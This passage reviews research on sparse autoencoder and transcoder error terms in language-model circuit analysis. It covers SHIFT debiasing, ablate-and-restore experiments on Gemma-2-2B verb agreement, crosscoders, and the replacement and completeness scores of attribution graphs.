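| Chosen latents ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The classifier's profession and gender accuracies both depend on how well it does on people who fit the training pattern and people who don't. Let s be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern, and t its accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who don't. Profession accuracy is (s + t)/2 and gender accuracy is (s + 1 − t)/2, so the gap s − t is twice the gender accuracy, minus one. In Pythia, the original classifier has s = 99.3% and t = 24.5%, a gap of about 75 points. After SHIFT, s = 92.5% and t = 84.5%, a gap of 8 points.

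Marks and colleagues seem to have left the errors in place when they ablated latents. They write only that they zero-ablate the chosen latents, but their general procedure adds the error back whenever they splice in an SAE. The random control also supports this reading. Ablating 55 random latents in Pythia changed both accuracies by only 0.1 points, and dropping the errors at the same sites would probably have changed them more, since a single residual reconstruction raises Pythia's loss by 0.24 to 0.58. The control is only indirect evidence, because the classifier averages activations over all tokens and might tolerate the loss of the errors.

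If the errors did stay, they and the remaining latents supplied at most a small part of the gender signal the classifier had been using. Retraining the classifier on the original, biased data strengthens this conclusion. Gender predicted every label perfectly in that data, so a classifier with easy access to gender could have relied on it again, but the gap in Pythia shrank to 4 points. However, the retrained classifier is linear and would miss gender information in a more complicated form.

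SHIFT and the completeness test both check whether the errors can replace ablated latents, and in both cases they couldn't. This is reassuring, but neither experiment shows that the model could work without the errors. The curves for verb agreement suggest that it often couldn't.

Gender is also unusually easy to detect from individual tokens in this task, as the post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows for Pythia. Of the 55 latents, 10 belong to the SAE on the token embeddings. Ablating only those 10 raised accuracy on profession to 85.6%, almost as high as the 88.5% from ablating all 55. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 72.3%, compared with 76% when all 55 were ablated. The post also reports that deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies, without using an SAE, gave a classifier with 93.7% accuracy.

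An embedding is the same vector every time a word appears, so a dictionary can easily learn common words such as "she". Pythia's embedding SAE explains 96% of the variance with an average of three active latents. Ablating the latents that encode gender removes that information before the first layer, so errors computed later in the same run can't contain it. SHIFT could therefore succeed even if the errors of later layers normally contain a lot of gender information. This assumes that the later errors are recomputed in the ablated run. If Marks and colleagues froze them at their clean values, SHIFT's success would be much stronger evidence that the later errors contain little gender information, but the paper doesn't specify which they did.

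Ablating only the 45 latents after the embeddings is a better test of the later layers. Profession accuracy then reached 84%, but worst-group accuracy was only 58.5%, so noticeably more gender information got through. It may have passed through the errors or through unablated latents, and the experiment can't distinguish these routes.

### What later circuit studies did with the errors

Counting each error as one node favors SAEs that reconstruct poorly, according to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report. The worse an SAE reconstructs activations, the more information ends up in its error, and the fewer latents a circuit needs. In the extreme case, an SAE whose reconstruction is always zero has an error equal to the whole activation, so a circuit of one error node per site and position would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. Circuit sizes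 that include error nodes therefore can't be used to compare SAEs unless the comparison also includes results without error nodes.

The method in that report drops the errors. It places SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 9B at four layers, about ten layers apart, whereas the method of Marks and colleagues would need three per layer. It trains a mask that learns which latents to keep, considering them together rather than scoring them one at a time, so that the circuit's preference between the right and the wrong answer matches the full model's. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. On a task about looking up keys in a Python dictionary, the averaged-gradient scores that Marks and colleagues use never recovered half of the performance without errors, while the trained masks did far better.

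These results show that a few reconstructions can support some behaviours without any error term. They don't contradict the severe damage in Gemma-2-2B, where Marks and colleagues removed the errors at many more sites. Matching a preference between two answers is also much easier than preserving the model's output in general, given how badly Llama's loss rose with only three or five SAEs. Because the mask is trained to match the metric, it could find latents that give the right number but aren't the ones the model normally relies on. The report checks for this by ablating random groups of 14 latents from a 55-latent circuit, both in the full model and in the circuit. The two lost similar amounts of performance in many of the tests, which is reassuring. But without runs that include error nodes, we can't tell how much the errors would have added.

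A latent circuit can fail by leaving out latents as well as errors. In a test of Gemma-2-2B on words that start with E, two latents at layer 5 had by far the largest average effects over 5,000 prompts. But on about 20% of the prompts, another latent had the largest effect, and its direction was usually unrelated to either of the two. A small circuit built from the averages would leave that latent out, and restoring the error at the same site wouldn't help, because the latent's contribution was never part of the error. The fair estimate of what the errors add is therefore the difference between circuits with and without them when all the latents are present, which is the upper end of the curves that Marks and colleagues plot.

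Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find circuits without interventions. They record latent activations on many inputs and fit a sparse linear regression that predicts later latents from earlier ones. The regression's residual contains everything the included latents can't predict, including whatever depends on the SAE errors, so you can't tell from the circuit how much of the behaviour the SAEs have missed.

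Keeping the errors as nodes raises the opposite problem, which affects the comparison with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuits and 40 to test them. Like Marks and colleagues, they included an error in an SAE circuit whenever its score passed the threshold. But they defined neurons differently. Marks and colleagues had used the entries of the output vectors at attention, MLP and residual sites, and few of those entries have any reason to correspond to a single concept. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's activations just after its nonlinearity, before the projection back to the residual stream.

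Circuits of these internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. When nodes were scored using gradients computed with linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That closed the remaining gap with the SAEs on MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include whole error vectors as single nodes. So the ratio of 50,000 neurons to 500 nodes in Gemma-2-2B mostly reflects the choice of neurons and the scoring method, and is weak evidence about the value of a dictionary. The comparison is imperfect because Arora and colleagues used a different model, and when only MLP neurons are nodes the attention layers presumably run as normal.

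Neurons have no error term, since their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. But at least the kind that Marks and colleagues used are harder to interpret than latents. Volunteers from a machine learning community rated the neurons with the largest effects on the biography task at 36 out of 100 for interpretability, and the corresponding latents at 81.5. Nobody in that study rated the MLP's internal activations, which may be easier to interpret than the neurons the volunteers saw.

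## Tracing where an important error term acts

The faithfulness curves show that residual stream errors matter for verb agreement, but not which layers' errors matter or what later layers do with them. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues investigated both questions in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* and describe their results as preliminary and partial. They tested Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs on agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model should prefer "go" to "goes".

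They first reproduced the faithfulness curves and, like Marks and colleagues, found that removing the residual stream errors lowered faithfulness far more than removing the attention and MLP errors. They therefore studied only the residual stream errors.

They scored nodes with plain attribution patching, which is faster than averaging gradients but can be badly wrong, so its estimates need checking. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between the estimated and exact effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. For the residual errors in Gemma-2-2B, Kutsyk and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation at the two token positions with the most important errors, "that" and the verb of the clause. In places the estimates were flat while the exact effects varied, so they rank the errors well but lose some detail.

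### Repairing the faithfulness score

Faithfulness divides m(C) − m(∅) by m(M) − m(∅), the difference in m between the full model and the model with every node mean-ablated. Kutsyk and colleagues calculated faithfulness for each prompt and averaged the results. Prompts where the model is unsure of the verb distort this average, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Suppose that on one prompt the full model scores 0.6, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 1.5. Faithfulness is then 1.0/0.1, or 10. If the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5 on each of twenty other prompts, this prompt raises the average to 0.95.

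Many of their prompts had faithfulness scores far outside the range from 0 to 1, and on most of these the full model's metric was between −1 and 1. They kept only the prompts on which it was above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The fully ablated model's metric never exceeded about 1, so the score's denominator, the difference between the two metrics, is now at least about 3 and can no longer produce huge scores by being close to zero. After this filtering, the faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526.

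The new average still doesn't describe a typical prompt, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Later averages may hide a similar split, so a score of 0.6 could mean that an intervention worked partly on every prompt or fully on only some of them.

Kutsyk and colleagues don't claim that the scores in the original paper were too high, partly because they selected circuit nodes by a different estimate. Marks and colleagues also define m as an average over prompts, so they divide only once. Suppose the full model scores 4.5 on each of the twenty ordinary prompts, the ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 2.5. Averaging before dividing then gives 0.51, even with the unsure prompt included. This method uses every prompt but hides the split between success and failure. Keeping only the prompts on which the model is confident reveals the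 split, but the results then hold only for that third of the prompts.

### Reading the circuit for a hypothesis

Nobody can label an error node from the texts that activate it, but the connections in a circuit show which nodes affect it and which it affects. Kutsyk and colleagues looked at these connections in the Gemma circuit that Marks and colleagues published, at the last token of the prompt, where the errors have their highest scores.

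Attention moves the subject's grammatical number to this token at layer 16. Before that layer, the errors at this token mostly influence later errors. The error at layer 17 has the highest score of all, and it strongly influences a latent for plural subjects at layer 18, which is the most important latent in the circuit up to that point. After layer 18 the errors' scores drop sharply, and this branch of errors stops influencing latents. An important latent at layer 19 also strongly influences the error at layer 20, but that error has a low score and influences nothing further.

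This suggested a simple hypothesis, which Kutsyk and colleagues call deliberately naive, that the errors up to layer 23 matter only because the model computes the important later latents from them. Under this hypothesis, the errors are no longer needed once those latents exist.

### Ablate and restore

The hypothesis predicts that the model can work without the errors if it has the latents. To test this, Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the residual errors at the last token in every layer except the last two, layers 24 and 25, while setting the highest-scoring residual latents back to their clean-run values. They varied how many latents they restored and in which layers.

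| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top latent at layer 18 | no real gain |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| The top 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The top 3 at each layer up to layer 21 | about 1 |

Restoring the plural-subject latent alone did nothing, so the naive hypothesis failed. A weaker version of the hypothesis did much better. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 had little effect by itself, but restoring them at layers 18 and 19 recovered most of the performance. So the latents at layers 16 and 17 lack something that the later layers need, and by layer 19 the latents supply most of it.

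The result held when Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated the errors at "that", the other position with high-scoring errors. Those errors act on the last token through attention, so in this version the researchers restored attention and MLP latents as well.

A successful restoration doesn't prove that the errors act only through the restored latents. Suppose an error at layer 17 has one relevant entry, e, which is 1 on this prompt and 0 on average. A latent at layer 18 computes f = 2e, a later error h copies e, and the metric is

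$$m = \min(f + h,\; 2)$$

In the clean run f is 2, h is 1 and m is 2. Ablating e makes all three zero. Restoring f alone brings m back to 2, but restoring h alone would bring m back to 1, so the error also acts on the output through h, a path that contains no latents. Restoring f does not show this path because f alone is enough to bring m to its limit. Kutsyk and colleagues note more generally that a failed restoration would refute the hypothesis, but a successful one does not rule out a second path through the errors alone.

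The restored latents also come from a run in which the model had already computed the right verb. Restoring latents closer to the output puts back more of the answer, and would probably repair damage unrelated to the errors too. The full recovery at layer 21 is therefore weaker evidence than the jump between layers 17 and 19. A useful control would be to ablate early latents instead of the errors and restore the same later latents. If the model recovered equally well, the restoration would show where the answer appears in the latents but little about the errors.

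### Which layers' errors matter

Ablating nearly all the errors at once may exaggerate the importance of most of them. To find out which errors cause the damage, Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated those in a window of four neighbouring layers, without restoring anything, and moved the window through the model one layer at a time.

The window from layer 14 to layer 17 reduced faithfulness the most. Faithfulness dropped when layer 14 entered the window and rose again when layer 17 left it. For windows in the early layers, faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1, and windows starting at layer 18 or later had very little effect. This fits the circuit diagram, in which the errors' scores fall after layer 18.

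Ablating the errors over a wider window of layers reduced faithfulness more. When Kutsyk and colleagues started at layer 0 and ablated the errors in more and more layers, faithfulness fell gradually, except for a sharper change at layer 18, and reached zero only when the range extended into the late layers. Across the experiments, layers 11 to 18 were the critical range, and ablating the errors there lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

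Ablating the errors at eight layers does much more damage than ablating them at four, which is odd because every residual error passes through every later residual site. Whatever the error at layer 13 contains must appear at layer 14 in either the latents or the error, so ablating the errors from layer 14 onwards should already stop the part that stays in the error. The errors at layers 11 to 13 may influence latents before layer 14, and the narrower ablation would not remove that influence. Another possibility is that later attention layers copy the subject's number again from earlier tokens, whose errors are intact. Ablating the error at layer 18 as well would remove more of what these attention layers copy.

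This kind of compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect, and Kutsyk and colleagues repeatedly warn about it. When the model makes up for an ablated component, the measured effect is smaller than the component's normal contribution. Self-repair could partly explain the small effect of the early errors, so they may still be important.

They also compared ablating the errors with ablating latents. In each layer of the window, they ablated the top latent, the top ten latents, or a "committee" of latents whose total score was just above the error's score. With four-layer windows in the early and middle layers, ablating either errors or latents did only mild damage, though ablating errors did somewhat more than ablating the committee. With an eight-layer window, ablating errors did much more damage than ablating latents, even when the top ten latents had a higher total score than the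 errors.

This could mean the errors contain something special, but each error node is a whole vector, and the distortion from ablating error nodes at eight consecutive sites may compound. Kutsyk and colleagues call the baselines questionable for a related reason. The ideal comparison would use errors made of known latents, but no such errors are available.

### Mean ablation, zero ablation and errors left in place

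Kutsyk and colleagues repeated the window experiment with zero ablation. Zero-ablating the errors lowered faithfulness more sharply than mean-ablating them, but for latents the choice of method made little difference. Since mean ablation keeps whatever is common to all the prompts, they take the result as rough evidence that the errors contain more information about the task in general than the latents do. This evidence is weak, because zero is a much less natural value for an error than for a latent. The errors must also vary at least somewhat with the prompt, because an error that was the same on every prompt would score zero.

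With restored latents the order reversed, and zero-ablating the errors gave higher faithfulness than mean-ablating them whenever the restored range included layer 18 or a later layer. Faithfulness reached 1.0 with the top 100 latents restored at each layer from 16 to 19. Kutsyk and colleagues found the reversal counterintuitive and don't explain it. The mean error may not be neutral. If it pushes the model slightly towards one verb form, or towards a typical sentence that doesn't match the restored latents, removing it entirely would help.

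With 25 latents restored per layer, the model generally did best when the error ablation ran through layer 23 and worst when it stopped at layer 18 or 19. This is also surprising, since one would expect the model to do better with fewer errors ablated. The reason is probably that Kutsyk and colleagues didn't restore the later errors to their clean values. They only stopped ablating them, so the model recomputed them from activations that the earlier ablation had already damaged. Each later site then received restored latents from the clean run together with an error from the damaged run. The mean error, by contrast, isn't affected by the damage on that prompt.

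The last two errors, at layers 24 and 25, behaved differently from all the others. Ablating the error at layer 24 greatly reduced faithfulness when only latents up to layer 20 were restored, but restoring latents up to layer 21 made up for the loss completely. No restored range made up for ablating the error at layer 25. This makes sense because layer 25 is the last site before the model converts the residual stream into scores for each token, so everything the earlier latents contribute has to pass through the latents or the error there. If the latents there miss some of the information about the verb, restoring earlier latents can't get that information past the ablated error.

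The error at layer 24 is harder to explain. It is the only error node in the circuit with a negative score, which Kutsyk and colleagues take to mean that patching it makes the correct verb form less likely. Yet two latents connect to it very strongly, and their influence through it strongly favours the correct form. An error node's total score can therefore be a poor guide to the paths through it. Kutsyk and colleagues' hypothesis was not meant to cover these two layers, where the model should already have finished computing the relevant latents.

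### Competing explanations

The hypothesis that the errors contain intermediate steps doesn't explain why a dozen SAEs would have no latents for those steps. Kutsyk and colleagues favour Anthropic's idea of cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the cross-layer version, several layers also compute a single feature together, each adding part of it to the residual stream.

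Suppose the finished feature "plural subject" is the vector (2, 0), and that layer 17 adds (1, 1) and layer 18 adds (1, −1) to form it. After layer 18, an SAE can learn a latent for the feature. After layer 17 there is only (1, 1), which doesn't correspond to a finished property of the text, so the SAE there may have no latent for it and leave it in the error. Ablating that error would prevent the feature from forming correctly. Kutsyk and colleagues call this account fairly speculative and say they don't fully agree on it among themselves.

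They also consider two rivals, and a commenter on their post suggested a third.

| Explanation | Content of the errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A feature built over several layers | Partial sums of one feature | Errors stop mattering once the finished latent appears, and a dictionary trained on several layers together leaves less out |
| Missed intermediate features | Complete features that have no latent | Restoring later latents may repair only part of the damage, and better SAEs turn some of the error into latents |
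| Redundant older features | An earlier mechanism that training has mostly replaced | Ablating the errors alone does modest damage |
| Unnatural activations | Whatever keeps the activation normal | An error from any similar prompt works about as well |

Redundant older features are the explanation that fits the evidence worst. If the latents were the main mechanism and the errors a leftover, removing the errors shouldn't reduce faithfulness to 0.13. Kutsyk and colleagues raise this objection, although they initially found this explanation somewhat more likely than missed intermediate features.

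They doubt that the errors hold missed intermediate features because the errors in the early layers connect to one another much more strongly than to the latents. That pattern would require about twelve SAEs in a row to miss the same features, in a task as common as verb agreement. But a feature that is hard for one SAE to learn will probably be hard for the others too. The SAEs share a training method, and they receive similar activations because the residual stream passes most of its content from one layer to the next. The same commenter described one type of feature they might all miss, which is small and occupies several dimensions. An SAE must use several latents to represent such a feature, and doing so improves reconstruction very little.

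Missed features would also explain the restoration results. They could help produce the latents at layers 18 and 19, so restoring those latents would repair much of the damage, and the remaining gap could come from other paths. The ablation experiments therefore don't distinguish this explanation from the cross-layer one. The case for the cross-layer account rests mostly on the judgement that it is implausible for so many SAEs to miss the same thing.

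The errors may matter only because they keep activations natural. In that case, the later layers fail to compute the right latents because a reconstruction without its error is unlike their normal input. The commenter proposed splitting the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, the predictable part accounts for roughly half of the error's variance. If restoring only the remainder repaired the model, this explanation would gain support. Kutsyk replied that swapping in the error from the prompt with the opposite subject shifts the model towards the other verb form, which an error without information about the prompt couldn't do. The commenter agreed that this makes the explanation much weaker, but thought that the errors could both keep activations natural and carry information about the prompt.

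Kutsyk and colleagues think their experiments make an independent path through the errors somewhat less likely, mainly because ablating the late errors alone has almost no effect, while ablating late latents has a large one. They expect the cross-layer account to explain, at best, most of the errors' role in this circuit, since it involves more than one latent and doesn't cover the last two layers.

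The relative-clause circuit in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which works without error nodes, is consistent with their view. The original model runs unchanged between the paper's four widely spaced SAEs, so it can build a feature over several layers without a reconstruction interrupting it. But a feature that SAEs miss wouldn't harm the circuit either if the model creates it and uses it up between two of the four SAEs, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper also notes that its method can't show how or when the model computes something, which is the open question about the error nodes.

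### Testing the cross-layer explanation

A more direct test would use a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads from and reconstructs several layers at once with one shared set of latents. Each latent has a decoder vector for each layer, and the vector's length indicates how much the latent contributes to reconstructing that layer. If a feature forms gradually over layers 11 to 18, a crosscoder might assign it one latent whose decoder vectors get longer across those layers.

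Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train crosscoders for this purpose, but many of the latents never activated, and the reconstruction wasn't good enough. They propose training a crosscoder on layers 11 to 19 of Gemma-2-2B and finding the latents that best match the important SAE latents, starting with those whose decoder vectors are longest at layers 18 and 19. The next step would be to check whether the lengths in earlier layers rise and fall with the error scores in the same layers. If they do, one could ablate the errors again, restore only those latents, and see whether this repairs the model better than restoring the top 25 SAE latents per layer. They also suggest choosing SAE latents for restoration by training a mask, as the Gemma 9B report does, since the top-scoring latents may not be the ones that the errors feed.

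Later work has weakened the part of this plan that depends on decoder lengths. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of the residual stream in four models, including Gemma-2-2B. They measured how widely each latent spreads over the layers in two ways. Both use a ratio, the sum of the latent's dependence on each layer divided by its largest dependence on any single layer:

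$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell}{\max_\ell d_\ell}$$

With eight layers, coherence runs from 1, when the latent depends on only one layer, to 8, when it depends on all of them equally. The average was above 7 when d was the length of the decoder vector, and about 2 when d was the change in the latent's activation after zeroing one layer's input. For example, a latent whose activation changes by 4, 3 and 1 for three layers and by 0 for the other five has a coherence of 8/4, or 2.

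A typical latent in a standard crosscoder can have long decoder vectors at nearly every layer even though its activation depends on about two layers. A match between decoder lengths and error scores would then be weak evidence that the model builds the feature across those layers, so the plan should also include measuring how the activation responds to each layer.

Demou and colleagues also propose an improved crosscoder. It forces the latents to share a small set of patterns across layers, and during training it hides the activations of randomly chosen layers from the encoder. These changes roughly doubled the average coherence measured by activation and reduced the reconstruction error by 25 to 50%. The improved crosscoder could make the experiment feasible, but hiding layers penalizes any latent that depends on only one layer, so some of the extra spread across layers may come from the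 training method rather than the language model.

Even a latent that really depends on many layers may not be a feature that many layers built, because the residual stream can keep a feature visible in every layer after the one that produced it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes features that persist from features that several layers form jointly. In Anthropic's first crosscoder results, many latents seemed to form gradually. The review notes that this fits cross-layer superposition, but also fits features that an earlier layer creates and later layers amplify. For verb agreement, amplification would mean that the plural-subject signal already points in its final direction at layer 17 but is too weak for the SAE to detect.

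Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ablate-and-restore experiment on another task or model. An easy extension would be to repeat it on the same prompts with wider Gemma Scope SAEs. If the errors contain complete features that the SAEs missed, the wider SAEs should have latents for some of them, and faithfulness with the errors ablated and nothing restored should rise above 0.13. If it stayed at 0.13, missed features would look like a less likely explanation. A rise would be harder to interpret, because a wide enough SAE might also learn latents for partial sums that occur often.

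## Error nodes in attribution graphs

Kutsyk and colleagues could follow errors from layer to layer because the circuits that Marks and colleagues build have connections both into and out of error nodes. In attribution graphs of the kind Anthropic published in 2025, error nodes have only outgoing connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph traces how the model arrived at its next token on a single prompt. The nodes are latents, token embeddings, error terms and the most likely output tokens.

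### The replacement model

The latents come from transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. These latents therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe an activation the model has already computed. The error term is y − ŷ, where y is the MLP's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

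$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

Here a^ℓ′ is the list of latent activations at layer ℓ′, and the matrix contains the decoder vectors those latents use to write to layer ℓ. In a per-layer transcoder, latents write only to the output of the MLP in their own layer.

The largest dictionary for 18L, a research model with 18 layers, has 10 million latents. It leaves a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active latents per token. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million latents and leaves an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active latents per token.

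The replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output, which drops all the errors at once. Attention still runs normally, but each layer receives activations distorted by the earlier reconstructions. With the largest dictionary for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Smaller dictionaries and per-layer transcoders matched less often. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompts from ordinary text and kept only those on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which contains many easy tokens.

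This is much better than the result for residual stream SAEs, where inserting 15 reconstructions left Llama-3.1-8B close to uniform guessing, although the models and measures differ.

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor guide to how the original reached its answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and store the attention patterns (how strongly each position reads from each earlier one), the normalisation denominators, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. The local replacement model uses these as constants. With the errors added back, its activations and outputs on that prompt exactly match the original model's.

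As with a spliced SAE, the exact match is no evidence of a good dictionary, because the stored errors guarantee it.

### Edges out of errors but not into them

With attention patterns and denominators fixed, everything between the output of one latent and the input of another is linear. The edges therefore have exact values. For a latent s that writes to a single layer, or for an error e, the edge into a later latent t is

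$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, v_s^{\top} J \, w_t, \qquad A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J \, w_t$$

where w_t is the encoder vector of t, and J is the linear map from the earlier site to the later one, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. For a latent that writes to several layers, the edge is the sum over those layers. All the edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation function.

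Suppose latent A gets 2 from a token embedding and 2 from an error node, so its value is 4. The output token's score gets 3 from latent A and 2 from another error node, so it is 5.

Neither error node has an incoming edge, although both errors depend on earlier activations in the original model. An edge into an error would have to pass through the MLP at that layer, and the transcoder is used to avoid that MLP's nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues therefore take each error as given, and they acknowledge that the graph does not explain where the errors come from.

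Error nodes can hide causes that lie inside the prompt. Suppose the error feeding latent A depends entirely on the embedding, because the MLP turned the embedding into a direction for which the transcoder has no latent. Latent A's value of 4 then comes entirely from the embedding, but the graph attributes only 2 to the embedding. If the error feeding A partly causes the error feeding the output, the graph shows two separate sources where the model has one chain. The errors that Kutsyk and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-2B formed such chains.

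### Replacement and completeness scores

To measure how much of a graph starts at error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these normalised edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

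In the small example, the output gets 0.6 of its input from latent A and 0.4 from an error node. Latent A gets half of its input from the embedding and half from the other error node.

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Token embedding | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Error feeding latent A | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Error feeding the output | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The replacement score is the total influence of the token embeddings on the output, which is 0.3 here. Embeddings and errors are the only nodes without inputs, so their influences add up to 1, and the errors account for the other 0.7.

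The completeness score gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from latents and embeddings, wherever those latents got their own input. One calculation that fits this description is a weighted average, in which each node's weight is its influence on the output and the output itself has a weight of 1. The output gets 0.6 of its input from sources other than errors, and latent A gets 0.5, so the score is

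$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.56$$

Graph completeness is largely unrelated to the circuit completeness of Marks and colleagues, for which a low value is good. A high graph completeness score is good, and calculating it involves no ablation.

Neither graph score predicts the effect of removing the errors. In the first worked ablation example, where the output was max(0, x₁ + x₃ − 2), the error supplied 1.5 of the 4 units in x₁ + x₃, but removing it reduced the output by three quarters. The scores measure shares of a linear sum, and a later threshold can cause a modest share to have a large effect or none.

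The replacement score also depends on how negative edges are treated, so scores computed under different rules are not comparable. Suppose the error feeding the output lowered the output's score by 2 instead of raising it. With absolute values, the replacement score would still be 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero. Under that rule, the output would get all its input from latent A and the replacement score would be 0.5.

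### Measured scores

The two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million latents in total, had the following scores for one short prompt that the model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoder for 18L | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures come from a single example. On average across 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders raised the scores more than any other change, and adding latents brought large but diminishing gains.

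The completeness scores in the table are nearly equal, so the gap in replacement scores probably comes more from path length than from the size of each error. If every node took 80% of its input from non-error sources, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps back and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path from an embedding to the output was 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

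Cross-layer graphs have shorter paths because one latent can replace a whole chain. On a prompt that gives Zagreb and Croatia and then asks for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen latents. In the cross-layer graph, these all collapsed into latents at layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read, and one missing latent is less likely to break them. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way too, part of the higher replacement score comes from skipping steps that the model takes.

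Readers usually see only part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors when they score what remains. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. A published graph's score therefore depends on how many nodes its makers kept as well as on the transcoder.

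Averages over ordinary text don't carry over to unusual prompts. In one test, the model refused a prompt, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, that asked for an Office macro to hunt for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They suggest the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. In their work on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

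Even a graph with a replacement score of 1 would have gaps that no error node marks. Because the attention patterns are constants, a graph shows which information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In one example, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model found the word by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. The graph also omits latents that other latents have switched off, since by default it includes only active ones.

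### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so its claims about the original model need testing. Ameisen and colleagues multiply a latent's activation by a factor M, often −1, and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, they apply the change over a range of layers at once:

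$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s v_s^{\ell}$$

where v_s^ℓ is the vector that latent s writes to layer ℓ. Inside the range, each MLP output keeps its clean value apart from this change, so the errors keep their clean values too. After the range, the model's own MLPs run on the altered activations, which corresponds to recomputing the errors. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

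In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one group of paths computes the rough size of the answer and another computes its last digit. The researchers tested this by reversing latents. When they reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which kept the tens digit but changed the last digit to that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

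Tests of direct edges are almost certain to succeed because, with attention patterns fixed, a latent acts on the next one through the same linear map that gave the edge its value. Effects further along the path are a better test of the graph. Across 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every latent in the graph and compared the resulting changes in later latents with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to the effects of ablations within a few layers.

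They often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal values to change the model's prediction, because setting them to zero did too little. They suspect their perturbations only partly capture the mechanisms. Errors could be one reason, since they stay unchanged inside the patched range and may contain some of the same concept as the latent.

A stricter test applies the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model and compares all later activations. The local model keeps adding the stored errors after the perturbation, so it can go wrong in the same way as any run with frozen errors. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably from layer to layer.

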